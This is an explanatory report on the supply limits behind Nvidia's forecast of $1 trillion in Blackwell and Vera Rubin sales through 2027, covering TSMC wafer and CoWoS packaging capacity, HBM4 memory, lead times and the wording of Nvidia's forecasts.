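# Supply limits on Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast for Blackwell and Rubin

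## What has to be made before Nvidia can ship a rack

On 16 March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the GTC conference that Nvidia expected at least $1 trillion in sales of its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems through 2027. He added, "we are going to be short" (Nvidia 2026, keynote transcript).

Nvidia designs the processors that run much of the world's AI. They are graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips first used for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Blackwell is the generation of data-center GPUs that made up most of Nvidia's sales in 2025 and 2026. Vera Rubin, which pairs Rubin GPUs with general-purpose processors (CPUs) called Vera, began shipping in the second half of 2026. Nvidia now brings out a new design every year instead of every two years (cloudmagazin, 2026), so its suppliers are usually preparing for one product while they make another.

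Nvidia has no chip plants of its own. It sends the designs for its main GPUs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. Other firms make the memory, circuit boards, cooling parts and cabinets. Nvidia counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain. The main product of this supply chain is the NVL72 rack, a cabinet in which fast links make 72 GPU packages work as one computer.

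### From wafer to working rack

A single order can include hundreds of racks. Nvidia is working with Noetra, a company in Japan, on a national AI facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, or about 382 racks.

Each rack starts as wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto each wafer, layer by layer, and then cuts the wafer into individual chips called dies. A Rubin GPU has two compute dies, which Nvidia describes as "reticle limited," meaning they are about as large as the printing equipment can expose at once. That limit is 26 by 33 mm, so a wafer has room for roughly 60 whole dies. A rack needs 144 of them, or about two and a half wafers if every die works. Some dies are always defective, and if the share that works, called the yield, were 60%, for example, the rack would need four wafers. The CPUs and network chips require additional wafers.

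While TSMC processes the wafers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips placed beside the GPU die so that data reaches the processor quickly. Each Rubin GPU carries up to 288 GB of the newest version, HBM4, in stacks twelve chips high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists eight stacks per GPU. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore needs 576 stacks, which contain nearly 7,000 memory chips.

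TSMC then uses its advanced packaging, called CoWoS, to join the GPU dies and memory stacks side by side on one base. Nvidia counts 12 chips in a Rubin package, which fits the Tom's Hardware description of two compute dies, two input/output dies, and eight memory stacks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Rubin GPU is the company's 'most advanced' AI architecture* describes Rubin as a "4x reticle" design, against 3.3x for Blackwell. Because the package is larger, a packaging line of a given size should turn out fewer Rubin GPUs than Blackwell ones. A bad joint at this stage is expensive because it can ruin good dies and memory.

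The package goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the system. Ibiden of Japan is a leading supplier. Test houses such as Taiwan's King Yuan Electronics then check the part before it moves on to a larger board.

Nvidia combines two GPUs and one Vera CPU into what it calls a superchip, and a rack holds 36 of these. Nvidia counts 30 chips on each superchip and 1,296 in the whole rack. The superchips account for 1,080, which leaves 216 for the other parts the rack needs, presumably the switches and network adapters. For its own-brand version of the rack, Nvidia lists nine NVLink switches to connect the GPUs, 144 ports for its ConnectX-9 network adapters, and 18 BlueField-4 data processors.

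Taiwanese manufacturers do most of the final assembly. Foxconn is the largest, and Quanta and Wistron are also important. Nvidia's *Hardware*, part of the manual for a Blackwell rack, describes 18 trays of processors and nine of switches, along with power shelves, a bus bar that distributes the current, a cartridge of copper cables and the piping for liquid cooling. Rubin's compute trays have no internal cables, fans or hoses, and Nvidia says the change cut the time to assemble a tray from hours to one minute. This saves labor, but manufacturers still can't finish a tray if a part such as a chip is missing.

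A customer can't use a delivered rack without a site, an electricity supply and a building, which Huang called "land, power, and shell" in the March keynote. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes an example 250-megawatt site with 1,536 GPU racks in four halls, on 157 acres, with a substation for power lines of more than 100,000 volts. Starting up a new generation of racks also takes work. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, spent months on joint engineering with Nvidia before it became the first AI cloud to get a Vera Rubin rack running and validated.

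### Blackwell and Rubin side by side

Blackwell racks come in two main versions, the GB200 and the later GB300, or Blackwell Ultra, which has more memory. The table draws on Nvidia's pages for the Blackwell architecture, the GB200 and the GB300, and on the Rubin pages already named. Rubin's process generation comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

| | Blackwell | Rubin |
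|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per GPU package | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors per GPU | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| TSMC process | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Memory type | HBM3e | HBM4 |
| Memory per GPU | 186 GB (GB200), 288 GB (GB300) | 288 GB |
| Memory per rack | 13.4 TB (GB200), about 20 TB (GB300) | 20.7 TB |
| GPUs and CPUs per rack | 72 and 36 | 72 and 36 |
| Power per rack | about 120 kW (GB200) | up to 227 kW |

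Much of the rack has stayed the same, including the number of GPUs and the number of compute dies in each GPU, but the inputs have changed. Rubin moves Nvidia's main product to a newer TSMC process, so spare capacity on the older lines can't be used to make it. Rubin needs no more memory than a GB300, but the memory has to be HBM4, which the memory makers had to develop and qualify as a new product.

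Nvidia has published two figures for Rubin's memory speed. Its article on the architecture gives up to 22 terabytes per second for each GPU, while its specification page, as of November 2026, lists 19.2. Nvidia gives no reason there for the lower number. A lower speed requirement would in principle let more of the memory makers' output qualify, which would matter a good deal if memory were scarce.

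Nvidia lists the rack's thermal design power, the level engineers plan cooling and wiring for, as 227 kW at the highest GPU setting. Its facilities overview gives 330 kW for a Vera Rubin cabinet, and Nvidia does not explain the difference. The lower figure seems more reliable for the rack itself because Supermicro, which builds the racks, works to it. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling "sized for 227 kW per rack". Actual use can be lower. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs if software shares out the power, which works out to about 180 kW of site power per rack. At any of these figures, a building with a fixed power supply holds fewer Rubin racks than GB200 racks.

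### The binding constraint

Since every rack needs every input, the scarcest one decides how many racks Nvidia can ship:

**racks shipped = the smallest, over all inputs, of (usable supply of the input ÷ amount needed per rack)**

The scarcest input, meaning the one with the least usable supply relative to need, is the binding constraint. Usable supply is what remains after losses, so a better yield raises it just as a new production line would.

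Here is an example for one quarter. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Usable supply | Needed per rack | Racks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU dies | 300,000 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Memory stacks | 900,000 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Packaging slots | 135,000 | 75 | 1,800 |
| Rack assembly | 2,200 | 1 | 2,200 |

Suppose Nvidia has enough memory for 1,500 racks and enough packaging for 1,800, so it ships 1,500. If TSMC adds 20% to its packaging capacity, there is enough packaging for 2,160 racks, but Nvidia still ships 1,500. If the memory makers instead raise their output by 40%, there is enough memory for 2,100 racks, but Nvidia ships only 1,800 because packaging becomes the limit. So news that a supplier has doubled its output of a part is little help in predicting Nvidia's shipments unless that part was the one in short supply.

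Real supply chains are a little more flexible than the formula implies. Surplus dies from one quarter can be stored for the next, and Nvidia can sometimes change what a rack needs by qualifying a second supplier or accepting a slower part. TSMC makes chips for many other companies, so the supply in the formula is only Nvidia's portion, which depends on what Nvidia has booked and paid for.

Power and buildings don't quite fit the formula, because they limit how many racks customers can switch on. Nvidia can still ship a rack to a customer whose building is late. But customers with nowhere to put their racks will eventually ask for later delivery, which will limit Nvidia's sales too.

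The formula counts racks, while Huang's forecast is in dollars. If memory runs short and Nvidia raises its prices, revenue can grow while the number of racks stays flat.

### Why Nvidia had to order most of 2027's supply in 2026

Chips take months to make. The terms of Nvidia's supply contracts are confidential, so the times given here are rough industry norms. An advanced wafer spends about three to five months in the foundry. HBM takes about half a year from the first wafer to a tested stack. Packaging and testing add a month or two, and boards, rack assembly and shipping perhaps another month or two.

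TSMC and the memory makers work in parallel, so the total time depends on the longest path, which runs through memory. That path takes about eight to ten months if the factories have room and nothing goes wrong. Even at eight months, any rack that ships before September 2027 will have started as wafers in 2026.

Production of racks for the last months of 2027 can start later, but only if suppliers have the capacity. They need roughly a year to order and install new equipment in an existing building, and two to three years to build a new chip plant, so a plant started in 2026 would come too late to add much supply in 2027. Suppliers rarely spend that money without a customer's promise, which is why Nvidia signs supply commitments. These oblige it to make purchases and capacity payments whether or not its own customers buy.

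Rubin's history fits these numbers. On a visit to Taiwan in August 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had sent TSMC six new chip designs and that "all of these chips are now in TSMC's fabs", according to TweakTown. CoreWeave had a validated rack by 21 July 2026, eleven months later. A first run takes longer than a repeat order because engineers have to find and fix faults in the design, so eleven months is closer to an upper bound for a product already in production.

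Because of the long wait, Nvidia has to commit to a volume well before it knows what customers will want. If it orders too little, it can't catch up within the year, and ordering too much leaves it paying for parts that it may not sell.

### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026 and fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. The third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 25 October 2026, according to Nvidia's results, and the fourth runs to 31 January 2027.

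That fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter was $115.8 billion, or about $9 billion a week, so the extra week can make growth look several percentage points faster than it is. Fiscal 2028 ends on 30 January 2028, so anyone who adds up quarterly reports to test a forecast that runs "through 2027" will include about a month of extra sales.

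## 2023 to 2025: advanced packaging becomes the first shortage

For most of the chip industry's history, packaging was a cheap last step. A packaging company fixed a finished die to a small board, connected it with fine wires or solder, and sealed it in plastic. This required much less precise machines than those used to print circuits, and chip designers seldom worried about getting enough packaging capacity.

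AI chips changed packaging because they need far more data from memory. One HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, so the eight stacks in a Rubin package have more than 16,000. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires over such a short distance. TSMC has to make the wires almost as fine as those on a chip, so it must build them on wafers in clean rooms, with equipment that takes months to arrive.

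TSMC has sold CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", since 2012. Nvidia has used it for data-center GPUs since 2016, but volumes stayed small until the AI boom. In its *Methodology* for AI chip components, the research group Epoch AI estimates 2025 spending on CoWoS at $8.3 billion, more than the $7.0 billion for processor dies.

### How CoWoS works

The original version, CoWoS-S, has four main stages.

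1. TSMC makes the interposer, a thin layer of silicon that sits under the chips and carries the wiring between them. It prints this wiring on a 300 mm wafer and adds copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, that carry power and signals down through the silicon.
2. Machines place the GPU dies and memory stacks face down on the interposer wafer. Each part has thousands of tiny solder bumps, which must line up with pads on the wafer. Heat melts the solder and joins them, and resin fills the gaps. This is the "chip on wafer" stage.
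3. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the vias show, adds larger bumps, and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module holds the dies and memory for one GPU.
4. TSMC or an outside company mounts the module on a substrate, adds a lid and tests the finished package.

Epoch AI assumes that a GPU enters this process about eight weeks before Nvidia sells it.

### Why larger packages use more capacity

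The industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, but the number of GPUs on each wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Blackwell's interposer would cover about 2,830 square millimeters, at 3.3 times the reticle limit, and Rubin's about 3,430, at four times.

If the Blackwell and Rubin interposers are both square, TSMC cuts them on a plain grid, and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, then a wafer holds 16 interposers for Blackwell but only 12 for Rubin. Rubin's interposer is 21% larger in area, but 25% fewer fit on a wafer because larger squares also leave more unused space around the edge. TSMC would need a third more packaging wafers to make the same number of GPUs.

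Interposer size also pushed TSMC to change its packaging method. A CoWoS-S interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC has to join several exposures to make one larger than the reticle limit, and a wide, thin sheet of silicon bends and cracks easily.

For Blackwell, TSMC moved to CoWoS-L, whose interposer is mostly resin with copper wiring. Small silicon bridges inside it carry the finest wires, such as those between the two GPU dies. CoWoS-L allows larger packages, but silicon and resin expand by different amounts when heated, which makes it harder to keep thousands of bumps aligned. It also costs more. Epoch AI assumes $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer and $12,000 for CoWoS-S.

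### The 2023 shortage and the 2024 Blackwell fault

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. TSMC could make enough dies but couldn't package them all. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was in CoWoS capacity and TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. He expected the problem to ease in about 18 months.

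TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, according to Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. To save construction time, TSMC bought a display factory in southern Taiwan from the panel maker Innolux in August 2024. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a weaker source because it is a blog post, forecasts that this site alone will pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, more than TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2024.

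Blackwell had a different problem in 2024, when too few of the first GPUs worked. Nvidia said in August that it had changed the GPU's mask, the template for printing its circuits, to improve the yield. In October Huang said the cause was a design flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault. Outside analysts suspected that parts of the new CoWoS-L package were expanding at different rates and warping, but Nvidia didn't give that level of detail.

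Epoch AI judges that the mask change had resolved the yield problem by late 2024, and Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. More packaging lines would not have fixed the problem, because they would have produced defective GPUs too.

Liu's forecast was about right. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed below 87% for the rest of the year, as new lines opened.

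The remaining one-sixth includes work for other chip designers and errors in the estimates, so those lines weren't necessarily idle. Epoch AI also notes reports that CoWoS-L stayed in short supply for Blackwell while stocks of CoWoS-S built up. The shortage therefore probably eased less for Nvidia than the average suggests.

### What TSMC has said about capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. On its October 2025 earnings call, managers declined to give a figure for 2026, according to a summary by VectorShift. They said only that capacity for making and packaging AI chips was very tight, and that TSMC was working to narrow the gap.

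The following summer, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said more bluntly in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering an analyst's question about EMIB-T, a rival packaging method from Intel. Wei welcomed it and hoped it would take some of the load off TSMC.

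On the same call, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and set aside 10% to 20% of it, roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It did not say how much would go to packaging alone. TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, and had added packaging plants to its plans for Arizona.

In October 2026 Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle size, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of that quarter's call. Packages nine and 14 times the reticle size are in development, so the number of packages per wafer will probably keep falling after Rubin. TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and should waste less space at the edges. Wei presented it as a way to control future costs.

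### What analysts estimate

The numbers in the table come from analysts and supply-chain reports. Capacity is TSMC's own and excludes outside packagers.

| Year | Capacity at year-end, wafers a month | Nvidia's wafers for the year | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 187,000 | 53% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 377,000 | 59% |
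| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 800,000–850,000 booked | more than half |
| 2027 | 200,000–260,000 (forecast) | no estimate | likely lower than in 2026 |

The figures through 2025 are estimates from Nenni and Epoch AI. At least one independent check supports them, since JP Morgan put Nvidia's 2024 use at 192,000 wafers, within 3% of Epoch AI's number.

TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, relayed a newspaper estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a news item from the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网), cited equipment makers who said TSMC had planned to reach 110,000 a month by the end of 2026 but would pass 130,000.

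TSMC added more packaging capacity than forecasters expected, but demand still exceeded supply. Nenni's article, written when the 2025 figures were still forecasts, projected 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for 2026. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, had thought a shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely, because packagers were expanding and US export limits would cut sales of AI chips to China.

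Zuhair's figure for Nvidia's 2026 booking, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, comes from DIGITIMES. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could process about 1.2 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's booking would then be about two-thirds of the total, well above its 2025 share. Part of the booking may be for lines outside TSMC, which would make Nvidia's share of TSMC's capacity smaller.

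Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to slip in 2027 as AMD packages more processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia's GPU output need not fall as a result. If capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, TSMC could process nearly 2 million wafers that year. Nvidia's share would then have to drop to about 42% before it received fewer wafers than it booked for 2026.

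How fast TSMC can expand in 2027 is less certain. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed the 200,000 figure to "market chatter". The Eastmoney item called 200,000 a low target and mentioned hopes of 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gave 260,000, but by 2028. The timing matters for the $1 trillion forecast because a line that opens in December 2027 adds nothing to that year's sales.

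TSMC can add packaging capacity only as fast as its equipment arrives. Chen wrote that, in July 2026, tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive and TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among suppliers. A tool ordered in December 2026 would arrive between July and September 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. A GPU has to enter packaging by about the start of November to reach a customer by the end of the year, so tools ordered after 2026 can add little to the supply of GPUs in 2027.

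### Work for outside packagers

TSMC can outsource some of the packaging. The easiest stage to outsource is mounting modules on substrates, because it is closest to what ordinary packaging companies already do. Making the interposer and attaching the chips are harder to outsource because they require equipment and skills closer to TSMC's own.

TrendForce's June 2026 article estimated that TSMC's packaging partners were adding capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000. AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and the large cloud companies were turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry.

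Some of these wafers may not substitute for TSMC's. If a partner only mounts modules that TSMC has already assembled, adding its capacity to TSMC's overstates the number of GPUs the industry can finish. The extra capacity helps Nvidia most when a partner can handle large CoWoS-L packages from start to finish.

### From packaging wafers to Rubin GPUs

The number of GPUs that packaging allows is:

**packages per year = wafers per month × 12 × packages per wafer × yield**

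Neither TSMC nor Nvidia discloses the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI estimates it for other chips from interposer size, and applying the same method to the four-reticle size reported for Rubin gives the 12 packages per wafer calculated above. That size is plausible. Four reticles cover about 3,430 square millimeters. Two dies at the reticle limit take up 1,716 of that, and eight memory stacks at Epoch AI's standard 11 by 11 mm take up 968, which leaves about 750 for the two input/output dies and the gaps.

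Epoch AI uses a yield of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S and a lower yield for CoWoS-L. More recently, Chen (2026) reported CoWoS yields above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. Since Rubin's package is new and larger, 95% seems a reasonable starting point for its yield.

At 12 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, every 10,000 wafers a month gives about 1.37 million Rubin GPUs a year, enough for 19,000 NVL72 racks.

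The estimate of Nvidia's total for 2027 also assumes that TSMC's capacity averages 165,000 wafers a month, halfway between 130,000 and 200,000, and that Nvidia gets 55% of it, a share that allows for the decline Morgan Stanley expects. If Nvidia used all of those wafers for Rubin, it would get about 12.4 million GPUs, or 172,000 racks. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value | GPUs, millions | Higher value | GPUs, millions |
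|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average TSMC capacity, wafers a month | 165,000 | 153,000 | 11.5 | 190,000 | 14.3 |
| Nvidia's share | 55% | 50% | 11.3 | 65% | 14.7 |
| Part of Nvidia's wafers used for Rubin | 100% | 80% | 9.9 | 100% | 12.4 |
| Packages per wafer | 12 | 10 | 10.3 | 14 | 14.5 |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 90% | 11.8 | 98% | 12.8 |

The lower capacity figure includes the eight weeks between packaging and sale, so 2027 sales depend on packaging done from about November 2026 to October 2027. The higher figure is based on the assumption that TSMC reaches 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Ten packages per wafer would be consistent with a larger interposer or one whose shape fits the wafer less well, and 14 would require TSMC to offset the rows instead of cutting a plain grid.

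Yield matters least because it is already so high that it has little room to improve. How Nvidia divides the wafers among GPU generations matters more. In 2027 it will still be packaging some Blackwell GPUs and starting on Rubin's successor, so 12.4 million is probably too high for Rubin alone. The estimate ranges from 6.6 million with every assumption at its lower value to 20.3 million with every assumption at its higher value.

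Such a wide range means that packaging estimates can't confirm or rule out a sales forecast on their own.

### Was packaging still the tightest limit in 2026?

Packaging held back AI chips in 2026. Wei said so in July, and Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that it was still short in September. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as one of the tightest parts of the AI supply chain. TSMC had not confirmed the price increase.

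It's less clear that packaging was the tightest limit for Nvidia. Wei was speaking about TSMC's customers in general, and Nvidia had reserved more capacity than any other customer. In November 2025, Huang praised TSMC's packaging operation and the memory makers for planning well with Nvidia, according to VectorShift's transcript. Other inputs were scarce too. Chen's September report listed TSMC's 3 nm wafers alongside CoWoS, and Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 84% of its CoWoS capacity.

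The size of the shortage also suggests that packaging was not the only limit. TrendForce's article put the CoWoS shortfall at about 20% in June 2026 and forecast that it would narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. In August, Huang said Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Supply Constraints* (2026). The two figures may not measure demand in the same way, but Nvidia has priority on the packaging lines, so if packaging were its only problem, it should have been missing less than 20% of its orders rather than about 30%.

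Packaging was therefore probably not Nvidia's tightest limit by the autumn of 2026, although it may have been at times earlier in the year. It is also one of the faster limits to relieve. TSMC can equip a packaging line in less than a year if it has a building ready, whereas the 3 nm plant it added to its plans in October 2026 will not start volume production until the first half of 2028.

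## March 2026: the $1 trillion forecast and "we are going to be short"

In March 2026, while TSMC was still racing to add packaging lines, Huang doubled Nvidia's sales forecast for Blackwell and Rubin from $500 billion, set five months earlier, to $1 trillion. Nvidia's executives described the forecast a little differently each time they repeated it.

| Date | Speaker | Amount | Period | Speaker's description |
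|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Huang | $500 billion | through 2026 | "visibility" |
| 19 November 2025 | Kress, finance chief | $500 billion | start of 2025 to end of 2026 | "visibility" into revenue |
| 16 March 2026 | Huang | at least $1 trillion | through 2027 | what "I see" |
| Same week | Huang, to analysts | $1 trillion "plus" | through 2027 | "demand forecast, purchase orders" |
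| 20 May 2026 | Kress | $1 trillion | 2025 through calendar 2027 | revenue "we foresee" |

### The first $500 billion

Huang gave the first figure at a GTC conference in Washington, where he said Nvidia had "visibility into half a trillion dollars" of Blackwell and early Rubin sales through 2026, according to *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Investing.com's transcript of the keynote. "Visibility" means that a company already expects the sales, based on orders or what customers tell it. Huang left China out of the total.

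He then said that the half trillion lay in "the next five quarters", which wrongly implied that it excluded everything Nvidia had already shipped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, clarified three weeks later on the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the figure covered the period from the start of 2025 to the end of calendar 2026. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether Nvidia had already shipped $150 billion of the total by the Washington conference, which would leave $350 billion for about 14 months, and Kress said yes.

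"The start of this year" could mean 1 January 2025 or 27 January, when Nvidia's fiscal 2026 began. Counting from 1 January adds a few billion dollars at most, because Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the whole quarter that ended that January.

Kress also said on the November call that Nvidia had shipped $50 billion that quarter, apparently counting it toward the forecast. Nvidia's data-center revenue that quarter was $51 billion, including about $2 billion from the older Hopper GPUs and $8.2 billion from networking. Without either, Blackwell sales would have been only about $41 billion. So "Blackwell and Rubin revenue" seems to include the network equipment that Nvidia sells with its GPUs.

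CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported from Huang's slides that the October forecast included sales of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, and that Nvidia had shipped 6 million. Huang counted each compute die as a GPU, though Nvidia usually calls the whole two-die package one GPU. Twenty million dies make 10 million packages, enough for about 139,000 NVL72 racks.

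Dividing $500 billion by 20 million dies gives $25,000 per die, and so does dividing the $150 billion already shipped by 6 million. Nvidia was therefore expecting about $50,000 per two-die package, including networking and other equipment. When Huang announced the $1 trillion in March, he did not say how many chips it covered. At $50,000 per package it would be 20 million packages, but the real number is probably lower, since Huang told analysts in November that Nvidia's share of a data center's cost rises with each generation.

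### When Huang first gave the $500 billion figure

In the March 2026 keynote, Huang said he had announced the $500 billion figure "last year at this time". Nvidia's (2026) brochure of conference highlights also dates it to "one year ago", but Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) dates it to October 2025.

Axios is right, since Huang presented the number as news in Washington ("We now have visibility"), and Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) reported it that day. The big number in March 2025 was a forecast for the whole industry's spending, of which Nvidia's sales are only a part. Nvidia's *GTC 2025* (2025) opens its key points from that month's keynote with a "$1 trillion computing inflection point", and Manufacturing Dive reported that Huang expected data-center construction to reach $1 trillion by 2028.

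Huang may have confused two conferences, since he mentioned the Washington event a few sentences later. The forecast actually doubled in five months, not a year, but Huang also extended the period it covers from two years to three. If the whole increase falls in 2027, Nvidia would have to sell about $42 billion a month that year, compared with the $25 billion a month needed to meet the October forecast over its last 14 months.

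### Two readings of "short"

In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote, Huang gives the $1 trillion figure, asks whether it makes sense, and promises to spend the rest of the talk on that question. He then says, "In fact, we are going to be short," and adds, "I am certain computing demand will be much higher than that."

"Short" could mean that Nvidia won't have enough chips for everyone who wants them, or that $1 trillion underestimates demand. It can't sensibly mean that Nvidia will miss $1 trillion, because Huang had just said "at least".

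The sentence about demand most easily fits the reading that Huang's estimate was too low. "That" refers to the $1 trillion, so he was comparing demand with his own number, and the question he had just asked was also about that number. He then talked about Nvidia's work on inference (running AI models after training) and new business from AI companies such as Anthropic, not about factories or memory.

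The same sentence is only partial evidence of a chip shortage. Demand above $1 trillion leaves Nvidia short of chips only if Nvidia can't raise its supply to match, and Huang didn't say that it couldn't. Still, his listeners had good reason to assume it, since minutes earlier he had told them that "you couldn't find a GPU if you tried". Companies also normally say "we are going to be short" when they expect to run out of something, and it would be an odd way to say that an estimate is low.

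Huang most likely meant that demand would outgrow the forecast and leave Nvidia short of systems. If so, the remark is good evidence of what he thought about demand and weaker evidence about supply. He was more direct about supply two months later, on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), when he said that "we'll be supply constrained throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin". But he said this in an answer about CPUs, while listing the different products that need Vera chips.

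### What the $1 trillion covers

Nvidia held a session for financial analysts on 17 March, the day after the keynote, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026). According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026), Huang told the analysts that the figure covered only Blackwell and Rubin and joked that it didn't have "94 digits of accuracy". He had kept the scope narrow so that people could compare the new figure with the old one.

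Huang named four things that he had left out:

- Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version of Rubin. In March 2025 Nvidia planned to release it in the second half of 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive.
- Feynman, the generation after Rubin.
- Products based on technology from Groq, a chip startup. Nvidia licensed the technology and hired the team around the end of 2025. Groq's design produces answers very quickly but handles less work in total than a GPU.
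- Vera CPUs sold on their own. In May, Huang put these at about $20 billion for the year. The Vera CPUs inside a Rubin rack are a separate business.

Rubin Ultra could matter most for anyone checking the forecast. If it arrives on time, some customers will buy it in late 2027 instead of ordinary Rubin, and those sales won't count toward the $1 trillion as Huang defined it. Nvidia could then miss the forecast even if its total sales that year were higher than expected. Outsiders will also struggle to tell how much of each product Nvidia sold unless it reports them separately.

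Sales to China probably make little difference to the forecast. Kress said in May that the US government had licensed sales of the H200 to Chinese customers but that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so those sales would not count toward a forecast for Blackwell and Rubin.

### Why demand is not a promise of delivery

News outlets mostly reported the $1 trillion as sales, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026) did. Nvidia (2026) called it revenue in its live blog of the conference, while its brochure described the earlier $500 billion as "demand". Huang told analysts that the number was based on purchase orders and forecasts of demand, but he didn't say how much came from each.

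The mix matters because a purchase order commits a customer to buy particular products, whereas a forecast is only an estimate of what customers will want, and they can usually change their minds at little cost. In October Huang had described the $500 billion as business "on the books", which makes it sound firmer than a total that includes forecasts. The brochure also describes the demand as "not speculative".

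Nvidia had recently expected orders for the H20, a GPU it had designed for China, but on the November 2025 call Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized." She blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million.

Nvidia can have a firm order and still lack the parts to fill it. It earns the revenue when it delivers, so an order for December 2027 becomes a 2028 sale if the memory arrives a month late. The forecast can fail because customers want less than they said or because Nvidia can't build enough, and the size of the order book doesn't measure the second risk.

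The forecast could also prove too low. In November, Kress said of the $500 billion figure that "the number will grow". Her examples were a new agreement with Saudi Arabia for another 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs over three years and a partnership with Anthropic, which was adopting Nvidia's systems for the first time.

### Why some investors found the forecast weak

Constellation Research reported that Wall Street saw weaker growth than it had expected, because Huang had reached $1 trillion by adding another year to the forecast. The forecast is one total for three years, so the more Nvidia sells in 2026, the less it needs to sell in 2027 to reach $1 trillion.

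Nvidia's count had reached $150 billion by late October 2025. Two more months at about $50 billion a quarter would bring the 2025 total to roughly $185 billion. The table shows how much would then be left for 2027 if the overall total were exactly $1 trillion.

| Sales in 2026 | Left for 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $315 billion | $500 billion | 59% |
| $350 billion | $465 billion | 33% |
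| $400 billion | $415 billion | 4% |

The first row assumes Nvidia sells exactly what it forecast in October. Kress had already said the October number would grow, so investors had reason to expect more for 2026. For anyone who expected $400 billion that year, the $1 trillion forecast implied almost no growth in 2027.

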